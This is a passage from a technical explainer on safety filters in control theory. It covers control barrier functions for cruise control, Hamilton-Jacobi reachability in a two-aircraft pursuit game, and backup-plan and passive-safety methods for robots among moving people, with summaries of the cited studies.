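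Suppose the follower is 15 metres behind, closing at 10 m/s, and its driver never brakes. A switching filter does nothing for half a second, until the gap is 10 metres, and then brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds. The quadratic program with α(h) = h starts braking immediately at 2.5 m/s², rises to about 3.9 m/s², and then eases off as the two speeds converge. Both filters prevent the collision. The quadratic program never brakes at full force, but it overrides the driver while the state is still some distance from the boundary.

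Ames and colleagues also put the driver's chosen speed into the quadratic program, as a goal that the solution may miss with a penalty. The solution must meet the safety condition, so the car drives slower than the chosen speed when the two conflict.

### Evidence from human drivers

People might prefer a filter that leaves them alone for longer, or one that corrects them more gently. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a racing simulator. Of 83 participants, 29 had a smallest-correction filter, 29 had a last-moment switching filter and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, then another five without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance, to account for a placebo effect.

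The racing simulator does not expose its equations of motion, so Oh and colleagues could not write down a barrier function. They instead trained a neural network for about three weeks to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest future margin if the car takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever was smaller. Their gentler filter required Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 V(x), where V(x) is the value of Q for the best available action. This is a barrier condition for discrete steps, and it lets the safety value fall by at most 30% per step. The switching filter used the same network, so the two filters differed only in how they intervened.

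The smallest-correction filter acted more often than the switching filter (30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%) but changed the driver's inputs less. Its corrections averaged 0.184 in size, compared with 0.305 for the switching filter, on controls that each ran from −1 to 1. Its drivers felt more in control, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied than those using the switching filter. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of the unassisted group, while the switching group felt less in control once the filter was on.

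The smallest-correction filter brought failures close to zero, significantly fewer than with no filter. It also had fewer failures than the switching filter, but that difference was not significant. The study therefore supports the smallest-correction filter as a better way to share control with a person, but gives little reason to think it prevents more crashes than the switching filter. The drivers sat in a stationary rig, so they rated smoothness without feeling any physical jolts.

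Drivers may have come to rely too much on the assistance. When it ended, average lap times got worse in both filter groups, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not significant, and ten minutes of assistance is too little to show what months of it would do.

### Finding a valid function

The cruise-control function was easy to find because full braking is obviously the safest policy, but most systems have no obvious safest policy. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods for constructing barrier functions work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complex robots. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) list finding a valid function among the field's main challenges, along with limited control inputs and constraints whose rate of change does not depend directly on the action.

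The gap in the cruise-control example is a constraint of this last kind, and there is a standard remedy, the *higher-order control barrier function*. It applies the barrier condition twice. Starting from h = d, define a new function

ψ = dh/dt + α₁(h)

and require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂(ψ). If both α₁ and α₂ are the identity (per second), then ψ = d − w. Its rate of change includes the follower's braking, and the condition becomes b ≥ 2w − d. This is now a usable limit on the action. At a closing speed of 10 m/s it requires no braking at 20 metres and 5 m/s² at 15 metres.

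At 12 metres, however, it requires 8 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. The quadratic program has no solution there, even though the car needs only 10 metres to avoid a collision. The construction does not account for the brakes' limit, so it produced a condition that a safe car may be unable to meet. Other choices of α₁ and α₂ move the problem to other states, and an engineer still has to check that every state in the certified set has an available action that satisfies the condition. Garg and colleagues present methods for constructing higher-order functions that account for input limits.

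A function can also respect the limits but certify too few states as safe. The second barrier function of Ames and colleagues requires a gap suited to the car's present speed, even though the car will need less room once it has braked to a lower speed. When the car is travelling at 24 m/s behind their 50 km/h lead car, the function requires a gap of about 61 metres. A direct calculation shows that a car braking fully at 0.3 g can keep to the half-the-speedometer rule from a gap as small as about 47 metres. Between 47 and 61 metres, the filter restricts a driver who could still stay safe.

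The safety value function avoids this waste. Hsu and colleagues note that if it is continuously differentiable, it is a control barrier function that certifies the whole maximal safe set.

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate such a value function for a racing car. The car has eight state variables, more than a grid can normally handle. The network needs to be most accurate at the edge of the safe set. Randomly chosen states rarely lie there, so Dallas and colleagues computed trajectories that only just avoid failure. Where these trajectories touch the boundary of the constraint set, they run parallel to it, as Nagumo's condition would suggest, because a car still moving outwards there would cross it.

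In the cruise-control example, the only such contact is at a gap of zero with a closing speed of zero. Following full braking backwards in time from there for t seconds gives a closing speed of w = 5t and a gap of d = 2.5t². These points form the curve d = w²/10, which is the boundary where h = 0. For the racing car, Dallas and colleagues integrated backwards numerically from many such contact points and added the results to the training data. They report faster learning, lower failure rates and a filter that takes about 3 milliseconds to compute. However, Hsu and colleagues warn that filters relying on a learned value have no guarantee unless something else verifies them.

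### Between one check and the next

The barrier condition applies at every instant, but a digital controller updates its action at intervals. Suppose a switching filter checks the cruise-control car every 0.1 seconds and measures a gap of 10.2 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Then h is 0.2 and the filter does not override the driver. At the next check the gap is 9.2 metres and h is −0.8. The filter brakes fully, but the cars still collide at nearly 3 m/s.

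Engineers often deal with this by switching slightly earlier, at a margin they tune by hand. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) proposes calculating the margin instead. The filter treats the doomed states as a new failure set and computes which states could reach it within one control interval if both the controller and the disturbances acted as badly as possible. It switches as soon as the system enters this expanded region. If the following car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², then in the worst case it shortens the gap by about 1 metre in 0.1 seconds and raises its closing speed to 10.3 m/s. The filter should therefore take over at 11.6 metres instead of 10.

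Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. The robot's main controller was deliberately designed to ignore the obstacles, and it updated its action every 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. The robot avoided collisions in 5 to 11 of every 100 runs using the ordinary boundary, and in 67 to 86 using the expanded one.

The improvement is large, but at least 14 runs in 100 still failed at every interval, even though the paper includes a proof that the method guarantees safety. The proof assumes that the fallback policy will keep the robot safe if the filter switches to it in time. Borquez computed that policy for a robot that can change its steering continuously, but the simulated robot had to hold each steering command until the next update. In discussing the results, Borquez accepts that the method therefore gives no guarantee. The cruise-control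 car would not have this problem, because its fallback is to brake fully and keep braking. The grid may also have contributed to the failures, because its cells were 2 centimetres wide and, with the expanded boundary, the median penetration into an obstacle was always less than that. Surprisingly, the expanded filter did best at the longest interval. Borquez suggests that this is because the margin allows for the worst case and grows with the interval, while the main controller, though unsafe, was not designed to cause collisions.

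A rule for each instant also depends on the model's assumptions about other drivers. The cruise-control function treats the lead car's speed as constant. If the lead car can also brake at 5 m/s², it stops in 40 metres while the follower needs 90, so the follower needs a gap of 50 metres, not 10. At 15 metres, where the rule required only moderate braking, an emergency stop by the lead car would make a collision unavoidable. *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) therefore includes the lead car's acceleration in the model from which it derives its barrier functions.

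## Two aircraft on crossing paths: safety against the worst case

A driver following another car can prepare for the worst by assuming that the car ahead will brake as hard as it can. But when two aircraft approach each other, the worst thing one pilot can do depends on what the other does, so finding the safe states means solving a game.

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) presents an algorithm for solving such games and tests it on a game whose exact solution was already known, the game of two identical vehicles.

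### The game

Two aircraft fly at the same height and the same fixed speed v. Each can change only its heading, and only at a limited rate. One, the evader, tries to keep its distance, and the other, the pursuer, tries to get close enough for a collision.

Two positions and two headings make six variables, but only the relative ones matter. Mitchell and colleagues place the evader at the origin, facing along the x₁ axis. The state is then how far ahead the pursuer is (x₁), how far to the left it is (x₂), and its heading relative to the evader's (x₃). If a is the evader's turn rate and b the pursuer's, with left turns positive, then

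dx₁/dt = −v + v cos x₃ + a x₂

dx₂/dt = v sin x₃ − a x₁

dx₃/dt = b − a

The term −v comes from the evader's forward motion, which brings anything ahead of it closer. The terms with cos x₃ and sin x₃ come from the pursuer's motion. The terms a x₂ and −a x₁ appear because the axes turn with the evader, so when it turns left, everything else swings to the right.

Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, sets the speed to 5, the turn rates to between −1 and 1, and the collision distance to 5. An aircraft turning as hard as it can therefore flies a circle of radius 5. The margin is

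g(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5

The relative heading x₃ does not affect the margin, so the failure set is a cylinder in the three-dimensional space of states.

A pursuer 6 units directly behind the evader leaves a margin of only 1, but the evader is safe forever if it flies straight, because the pursuer is no faster. A pursuer 14 units straight ahead and flying towards the evader leaves a margin of 9, but it can force a collision by moving as the evader's reflection in a mirror halfway between them, turning right whenever the evader turns left and vice versa. The evader starts 7 units from this mirror. Even in its tightest turn, it advances 5 units before it is flying parallel to the mirror, which brings it within 2 units of the mirror and so within 4 units of the pursuer. The same strategy works from any head-on distance below 15 units.

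If both pilots turn hard right instead, as aviation rules require of pilots meeting head-on, the aircraft never come closer than √(14² + 10²) − 10, or about 7.2 units. So "doomed" has a weaker meaning here than it had for the braking car. A crash is not certain, but the evader can no longer guarantee avoiding one.

### What each side knows

The safety value is now the result of a contest. The evader tries to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and the pursuer tries to make it as small as possible. Over a horizon of length τ,

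V(x, τ) = min over strategies of the pursuer [ max over turns of the evader [ min over times up to τ of g ] ]

The evader can guarantee safety over the horizon if V is zero or more. The pursuer's strategy is a rule for responding to whatever the evader does, so the pursuer does not commit first, even though its minimum comes first in the formula.

The result depends on what information the pursuer's rule can use. Mitchell and colleagues allow the pursuer *non-anticipative strategies*, which can respond to the evader's past and present turns but not to future ones. Formally, if two plans of the evader are identical up to some moment, the pursuer's responses to them must also be identical up to that moment. The mirror strategy is non-anticipative because it copies each of the evader's turns at the same instant.

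Mitchell and colleagues considered three other arrangements:

- Both sides could fix their whole plans in advance, but this does not describe aircraft that steer in response to what they observe.
- The pursuer could see the evader's entire future plan, which would make it unrealistically strong.
- Both sides could react only to the current state. This is closest to reality, but it is hard to turn into a differential equation.

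A non-anticipative pursuer knows the evader's current turn rate in addition to everything that a pursuer reacting to the state knows. This knowledge can only lower the value. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately give the pursuer this advantage so that the calculation may classify a safe state as doomed but not the reverse.

Such an advantage can decide a game. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, where one wants to get past and the other wants to block the way. Each steps to one side, and whoever sees the other's step before choosing their own can always succeed.

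In the aircraft game, though, the advantage makes no difference. The two turn rates appear in separate terms of the equations, so neither pilot's turn changes which turn is best for the other at that instant. Mitchell shows that the order of play does not matter in such systems.

The same method covers disturbances that nobody chooses, such as wind. Bansal and colleagues explain that the wind does not have to react to the controller for the method to make sense. One of the gusts the model allows will be the worst for the chosen control, and the guarantee has to hold against that gust.

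If an engineer treats an unknown constant, such as an aircraft's mass, as a disturbance, the worst-case calculation allows the constant to jump between values in whatever way does the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this may be too pessimistic for quantities that are constant or change slowly. The method also doesn't account for how likely the worst case is.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

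As the time step of value iteration shrinks towards zero, the recursion for a system with an opponent becomes a partial differential equation, the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*:

∂V/∂τ = min{ 0, H(x, ∇V) }, starting from V(x, 0) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over a [ min over b of p · f(x, a, b) ]

Here f is the list of the three rates of change given above, and p stands for the gradient ∇V. The parts work as follows:

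- **V(x, 0) = g(x).** With a horizon of zero, only the present margin counts.
- **∂V/∂τ** is how fast the value changes as the horizon gets longer.
- **∇V** has three components, p₁, p₂ and p₃. They measure how much the value would change if the pursuer were slightly further ahead, slightly further left, or pointing in a slightly different direction.
- **p · f** is the rate at which the value changes as the aircraft move.
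- **H**, the *Hamiltonian*, is that rate when the evader turns to make it as high as possible and the pursuer turns to make it as low as possible.
- **The minimum with 0** ensures that the value never rises as the horizon gets longer, because looking further ahead can reveal a worse moment but cannot remove one.

For the two aircraft, Mitchell works out the Hamiltonian explicitly. With turn rates of at most 1, it is

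H = −p₁v + p₁v cos x₃ + p₂v sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|

The first three terms are the effect of both aircraft flying straight. The fourth is what the evader gains by turning, and the last is what the pursuer gains. Each aircraft does best by turning as hard as it can, and the sign of the expression between the bars determines the direction. The solution therefore also gives the evader a steering rule.

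In the head-on example, the gradient at a horizon of zero is (1, 0, 0), because only the distance ahead affects the margin. Both turning terms are therefore zero, and H = −5 − 5 = −10, which means the aircraft close in at a speed of 10. Turning cannot change the distance immediately, just as braking could not immediately change the gap to the car ahead. Over longer horizons, the value also depends on heading, so the turning terms affect H.

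V usually has kinks, for example where turning left and turning right are equally good for the evader. V has no gradient at a kink, so the equation cannot hold there in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians instead use a weaker kind of solution, the *viscosity solution*, which is unique and continuous. Mitchell and colleagues prove that this solution identifies exactly the states from which the pursuer can force a collision within the horizon.

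### Freezing the motion

Without the minimum with 0, the equation describes a simpler game in which only the final margin counts, so an evader can win by flying into the failure set and out the other side. Suppose the aircraft start 14 units apart, head-on, and both fly straight. They are within 5 units of each other from time 0.9 to time 1.9. By time 3 they have passed through each other and are 16 units apart, so the margin at that time is 11.

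To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues give the pursuer an extra control, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all the rates of change. The aircraft move normally at 1 and stop at 0. Once the pursuer has brought the aircraft within collision distance, it can freeze them there until the final check. It doesn't need to know the future, because it can freeze the motion as soon as they come within that distance.

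The extra control does not create collisions that the real aircraft could have avoided. Slowing or freezing the motion changes how far the aircraft travel along a trajectory, but it does not take them to any new states. If the evader can stay out of the failure set throughout the real game, it can also end the frozen game outside that set. If it cannot, the pursuer can force a collision and freeze the motion there. Checking the final state of the frozen game is therefore equivalent to checking the whole trajectory of the real game.

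This also explains the minimum with 0. The pursuer wants the value to change at the lowest possible rate. If H is negative, it lets the motion run and the rate is H; if H is positive, it freezes the motion and the rate is zero. The rate is therefore min{0, H}.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* uses another version of the equation, which lets the value change freely at each step and then caps it at the margin. The two versions give the same value as long as the dynamics and the failure set do not change over time. But Mitchell and colleagues report that an earlier formulation of theirs worked numerically but was wrong for some nonconvex problems.

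### Forward or backward, set or tube

The calculation for the game works backward from the failure set. An engineer could also work forward from the system's initial states. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) compares eight constructions, which come from three two-way choices. The calculation can run forward or backward. It can produce a *reach set* for one exact time or a *reach tube* for all times up to a limit. The set or tube can be *maximal*, containing every state for which some input produces a connecting trajectory, or *minimal*, containing only the states for which every input does.

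If safety must hold for every possible input, all four maximal constructions give the right answer, as long as the engineer checks the reach sets at every time. But when a controller chooses the input to keep the system safe, only the minimal backward tube always gives the right answer.

An example from Mitchell shows how the backward set fails. A vehicle moves along a line according to dx/dt = b − 2, where its controller can choose any b between −1 and 1. It starts between 1 and 2, and the failure set is the interval from −1 to 0. Whatever the controller chooses, the vehicle moves left at a speed between 1 and 3, so it has to enter the failure set.

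However, for any moment fixed in advance, the controller can be elsewhere, either by holding back or by hurrying past. The minimal backward set for time t runs from 3t − 1 to t and is empty once t exceeds 1/2. It never includes the starting states, so a check based on it would pass the vehicle as safe. The tube runs from −1 to t and includes all the starting states by time 2.

The set fails for the same reason that finite horizons gave the wrong result for the faulty car. The time is fixed before the controller chooses a plan, so the plan only has to work at that time. The tube requires one plan that works at every moment.

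Mitchell's second example shows why the forward tube fails. A vehicle moves right at speed 1 and can move up or down at a speed of up to 1. An obstacle lies 3 units beyond the right-hand edge of the region where the vehicle may start. The obstacle and the region are centred on the same horizontal line.

| Height of starting region | Height of obstacle | Avoidable from every start? | Backward tube | Forward tube |
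|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | yes | safe | safe |
| 8 | 4 | yes | safe | unsafe |
| 4 | 8 | no | unsafe | safe |

A tall obstacle is dangerous because a vehicle heading for the middle of it has to move 4 units sideways and has time for only 3. Each vehicle can choose its own way round, so a tall starting region adds no danger. The minimal forward tube still makes the region look dangerous, because the tube includes a point whenever, for every input, some starting state leads there. That starting state may be different for each input, and a vehicle that starts there can use another input.

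Backward calculation can magnify small rounding errors, because trajectories that draw together as time runs forward spread apart as it runs backward. Mitchell examined a model of a circuit used in electronic counters and estimated that errors in a backward calculation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more over the length of one short simulation. Forward calculations have verified that the same circuit works for every permitted input signal.

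### Tests against the exact solution and real traffic

A. W. Merz solved the game of two identical vehicles by hand in 1972, with the pursuer at the origin. Mitchell reworked the solution with the evader at the origin and calculated about 240,000 points on the exact boundary of the tube, where the computed value should be zero. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell's width. The largest errors were about one cell wide and lay near the sharp edge at the front of the tube. A simpler numerical scheme had an average error of nearly a whole cell.

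The tube stops growing at a horizon of about 2.6 time units, less than half the time an aircraft needs to fly a full circle. A state outside the tube at that horizon is therefore safe forever.

For safety, the largest error matters more than the average, and it can go in either direction. The largest error was about 0.2 units on the finest grid with reported errors, so the calculation could classify a doomed state within that distance of the boundary as safe. Mitchell and colleagues point out that methods from viability theory can guarantee that any error is on the cautious side, though they locate the boundary less precisely on the same grid.

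Mitchell and colleagues also summarise a test on air traffic. Controllers must keep aircraft at cruising height at least five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft, the researchers played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the evader, using speeds and turn rates from flight data. They flagged a conflict if either aircraft was inside the other's tube. In one case, a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco conflicted with a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller resolved this by telling the Philadelphia flight to descend.

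They ran about 1,600 such examples with data from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. That is few for a method that treats every other aircraft as an attacker, perhaps because airliners at cruising speed turn so slowly that an attacker could do little more than an ordinary pilot. The summary does not give the number of real conflicts among the examples, so the strength of the evidence that the method misses none is harder to judge.

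### The cost of more dimensions

The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it did for value iteration. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so with n points along each of d dimensions the total work grows as nᵈ⁺¹. Halving the width of the cells makes the calculation 16 times as long in three dimensions and 128 times as long in six. Relative coordinates were so useful because, with 100 points per dimension, they cut the grid from a trillion points to a million. A third aircraft would bring the number of variables back to six.

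In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. In October 2026, the dissertation on robot navigation still put the usual limit at roughly five or six, so two decades of faster computers have raised the limit by only about one dimension.

Some systems can be split into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that computed exact tubes for a ten-dimensional drone model by solving several small problems and combining the results. When the parts do not separate completely, engineers can treat the variables that connect them as disturbances, which makes the result more cautious than necessary but still safe.

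Neural networks avoid the grid. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, represents V by a network and trains it to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at sampled states. Dallas and colleagues note that DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary as systems become more complex. Later methods can handle far more dimensions than a grid can. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) solves problems with 2 to 50 dimensions, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reaches 80.

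Feng and colleagues use the fact that the best action is usually an extreme one, like the hardest turn in the aircraft game. Their program tries the two extremes of each control, compares the values of the resulting states, and trains a policy to imitate the better choice. It works backwards from the end of the horizon in short windows and freezes each finished window before starting the next, so the network doesn't learn from values that keep changing. They also trained a safety filter that takes more than 16,000 sensor readings as input and used it on a small physical racing car. Those readings are network inputs, so their number is not comparable with the 80 state variables.

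A trained network never satisfies the equation exactly, and the direction of the error matters. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so it can call doomed states safe as readily as it calls safe states doomed. Their method, like the navigation dissertation's, keeps the network's value from exceeding the margin. It also trains the network to satisfy a stricter equation, in which the value must fall faster by a small amount ε as the horizon grows. They prove that the exact solution of this equation is never above the true value and at most ετ below it. A second part of the training keeps the network from calling every state unsafe.

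Givens and colleagues compared this method with DeepReach and another learned solver on four systems: the two-aircraft game, a six-dimensional system, a nine-dimensional system with several vehicles, and a 13-dimensional drone. The method misclassified the fewest unsafe states and had the fewest collisions in every setting tested. But the proof covers the exact solution of the stricter equation, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues show how to correct for the network's largest error, but finding that error would require checking every state, and a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate.

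Results also become harder to check independently as the number of dimensions grows. For the two aircraft, Mitchell could compare the computed tube with an exact solution. The navigation dissertation had no practical numerical reference for its systems with up to 13 state variables, and assessed the learned functions by simulating trajectories. Simulation can reveal a failure, but it tests only some of the disturbances that a worst-case guarantee must cover.

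## A robot among moving people: backup plans and weaker promises

The pilot in the aircraft game had one opponent and prepared for anything that opponent could do. A self-driving wheelchair in a railway station has dozens of people around it, some hidden behind others. Hardly anyone wants to collide with it, but anyone may change direction at any moment. The strength of the wheelchair's safety guarantee depends on how much its designers assume about these people.

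### Inevitable collision states

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. In symbols, a state s is an inevitable collision state if

for every control sequence φ there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision

where φ(s, t) is the state the robot reaches from s after t seconds under φ. This is a doomed state for the case where failure means collision. Because the obstacles may move, the definition depends on where everyone else will be, as well as on the robot's own speed and brakes. Bekris, in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, a survey of ways to detect such states, takes each obstacle's future path as known. If the prediction changes, the same robot at the same spot and speed can go from safe to doomed.

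A planner also has to consider the obstacles together. Suppose two trolleys roll side by side towards a robot in a corridor. The robot could dodge either trolley alone by moving to the other side of the corridor, but it cannot dodge both. Bekris describes a fast approximation that finds the inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately and then merges the results, so it can wrongly label this robot safe.

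An exact check would have to cover infinitely many trajectories of infinite length, so practical programs try a small number of evasive manoeuvres. If one works, the state is safe. Otherwise, the program treats the state as doomed. It may therefore reject some safe states, but it never misses a doomed one.

Among fixed obstacles, braking is the obvious manoeuvre to try. Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, add one manoeuvre for each moving obstacle, in which the robot matches the obstacle's velocity and then copies its motion. As long as their velocities stay equal, the two never get closer. Braking is the special case in which the obstacle is standing still. The method requires that the robot can move as the obstacle does and that the obstacle's future motion is known.

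### Three criteria for safe motion

*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) proposes that a robot choosing its next move should consider its own dynamics, the future motion of other objects, and an unlimited time horizon. The example of a robot on a straight track shows why each criterion matters.

Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². It needs 1.125 metres to stop before a wall. If a trolley is rolling towards it at 1.5 m/s instead, stopping is not enough, because the robot then has to back away as fast as the trolley approaches. The distance it needs is

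(v + w)²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, w the trolley's speed and a the robot's acceleration. This comes to 4.5 metres, four times as much as for the wall. A robot that starts 4.5 metres away and merely stops will have the trolley about 1.1 metres in front of it, and the trolley will hit it three quarters of a second later.

From 4 metres away, the trolley hits the robot within 2 seconds even if the robot brakes and reverses as hard as it can. A planner that looks only 1.5 seconds ahead will still find a plan with no collision in that time. A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem in general, because the collision may lie arbitrarily far in the future. Fraichard accepts exceptions, such as fixed obstacles, where a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough, as it was for the car braking before a wall.

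Fraichard then examined collision-avoidance methods that robots were already using in public places. Each failed at least one criterion:

| Method | Robots that used it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness Diagram | Rackham, a museum guide in Toulouse | treats moving people as stationary |
| Dynamic Window | Minerva, Rhino and Robox, guides at museums and an exhibition | allows for braking, but treats moving people as stationary |
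| Velocity Obstacle | MAid, a wheelchair tested at Ulm's central station | predicts people's motion, but ignores collisions beyond a chosen horizon |

These robots had all worked in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that this was only because people avoided the robots, and that the robots could have hit someone in a crowd of blind people. The paper does not test this conjecture, but because the robots worked among attentive people, their good record cannot show how safe they were on their own.

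### How a short plan can cover all time

A robot cannot simulate an endless trajectory, but it can simulate a short one that ends somewhere it can stay. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, built a controller called PassAvoid on this principle. Its fallback is to brake to a standstill and remain there. It works as follows:

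1. The robot starts at rest, so it already has a verified fallback plan, which is to stay where it is.
2. In each cycle, the controller considers several actions for the next time interval. For each one, it simulates the action followed by braking to a standstill.
3. If a simulated trajectory has no collision before the robot stops, the controller may carry out that action. The braking part of the trajectory then becomes the fallback plan for the next cycle.
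4. If no new action passes, the controller carries out the first step of the existing fallback plan. The rest of that plan is still verified.

In both cases the robot begins the next cycle with a verified plan, so by induction it always has one. The controller never has to compute the maximal safe set, but it needs a prediction cautious enough that new sensor readings cannot invalidate a plan it has already verified.

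Two details keep the argument valid in a digital controller. PassAvoid tries only a sample of the possible actions, which could miss all the safe ones, so it always includes the first step of a verified braking plan. It also uses only braking plans that hold each command constant for a full control interval, so the robot can carry them out exactly. Borquez's steering robot could not carry out its fallback policy exactly, so the method lost its guarantee.

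Longer plans take time to compute. While the robot follows one plan, it computes the next from observations that will be out of date by the time that next plan begins. In *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues (2014) therefore require each prediction to cover both the cycle spent planning and the cycle spent driving, so a cycle must be shorter than half the prediction horizon.

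### When to fall back

How much a robot can get done depends partly on when it switches to its fallback policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that differ mainly in when they switch.

*Model predictive shielding* checks a single switching time. It simulates the task policy for one control interval and the fallback policy after that. If the simulated trajectory stays out of the failure set and ends in a known safe set, the task policy may act. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

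A *backup control barrier function* is the smallest safety margin along the trajectory the robot would follow if it switched to the fallback policy now, including its margin for ending inside the safe set. This function is easy to compute but more cautious than the safety value function, because it considers only the fallback policy instead of taking the best minimum over all policies. The filter then applies the smallest sufficient correction, as in the cruise-control example.

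*Gatekeeper* simulates many switching times, up to a chosen horizon, and picks the latest one that works. The task policy can then continue until that time, even if an earlier switch would have failed.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy run unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does. This holds because the switching times that gatekeeper tries include the only one that shielding checks. They prove the same for backup barrier functions, except possibly at the edge of the region where that filter does not intervene.

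They also tested the methods in a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot could take refuge in a pocket in the side wall or at its goal. In a second simulation, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with a moving vehicle in the next lane. The car's fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

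| Filter | Task policy in control, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Task policy in control, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then left the pocket. Gatekeeper can accept a plan that continues to the goal and stays there, even when turning back to the pocket would fail. On the motorway, the other two filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear.

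Gatekeeper took about 10.9 milliseconds per decision in the hallway, compared with 1.3 for shielding, but simulating the candidate plans in parallel removed the difference. Its dependence on prediction is harder to remove. The guarantee holds only if the obstacle moves as predicted throughout the plan, and the longest candidate plan in the hallway lasted 22 seconds. That assumption is reasonable for an obstacle that repeats the same run, but few people in a station are that predictable.

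### When people may move in any way

Suppose the robot knows only the highest speed at which anyone can move. A person could then be anywhere in a disc around their present position, and the disc's radius grows at that speed. Someone may also be standing just out of view, so the area the robot can count on being empty shrinks from its edge at the same speed. Eventually a person could be anywhere, so no state is safe forever.

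In one simulation by Bouraine and colleagues, the robot could see up to 80 metres and other objects could move at up to 15 m/s, so all the space known to be free would disappear within 5.3 seconds.

Stronger assumptions can restore the original guarantee. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that a robot on a flat surface can always avoid moving objects if its top speed is a large enough multiple of theirs. They point out that such conditions rarely hold in the real world, and choose a weaker guarantee.

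PassAvoid guarantees *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. It does this by keeping the robot out of *braking inevitable collision states*, from which every braking trajectory hits something before the robot has stopped.

In reachability terms, this shrinks the failure set from all collisions to those in which the robot is moving. A robot at rest can then avoid failure forever by staying at rest, whatever anyone else does. The robot also needs to predict people's motion only until it has stopped. At 15 m/s with brakes of 7 m/s², stopping takes 2.1 seconds and 16 metres. An object coming straight at the robot covers another 32 metres in that time, so the robot needs about 48 metres of clear space ahead, well within its 80-metre view.

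Passive safety would prevent all collisions if everything that moved obeyed it, because at least one party to any collision must be moving.

Bouraine and colleagues tested PassAvoid in two simulations without giving it the future motion of the other objects. In the first, the robot was on a line between a fixed object and another that was moving toward it. The robot slowed down, stopped, and backed away until it reached the fixed object. It was standing still when the moving object hit it at 7 seconds.

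In the second simulation, the robot moved among 22 moving objects that did not react to it or to each other, much like the crowd Fraichard had imagined. Over several runs, the robot was at rest whenever a collision happened. This agrees with the proof, but the paper does not report the number of runs or collisions, so we cannot tell how often such a robot would be hit. The program was also set to keep the robot moving when it could, because a robot that stayed parked would also have satisfied the guarantee. Bouraine and colleagues acknowledge that PassAvoid may lead the robot into a collision it could have avoided, because it plans only the next action.

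### What each promise gives up

Researchers have proposed several other guarantees between full safety and none:

| Promise | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Safe forever | no collision at any time | requires strong assumptions about everyone's future motion |
| Passive safety | the robot is at rest in any collision | others may still hit it |
| Passive friendly safety | the robot is at rest, and the other party had time to stop or avoid it | people who do not react may still hit it |
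| τ-safety | no collision for the next τ seconds | says nothing about later collisions |
| Probabilistic safety | an estimate of the risk of collision | allows some failures even if the model is right |

Passive friendly safety rules out stopping directly in front of a cyclist, which passive safety allows. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer study both properties formally in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*. The friendly version assumes that other people are paying attention and are not hostile.

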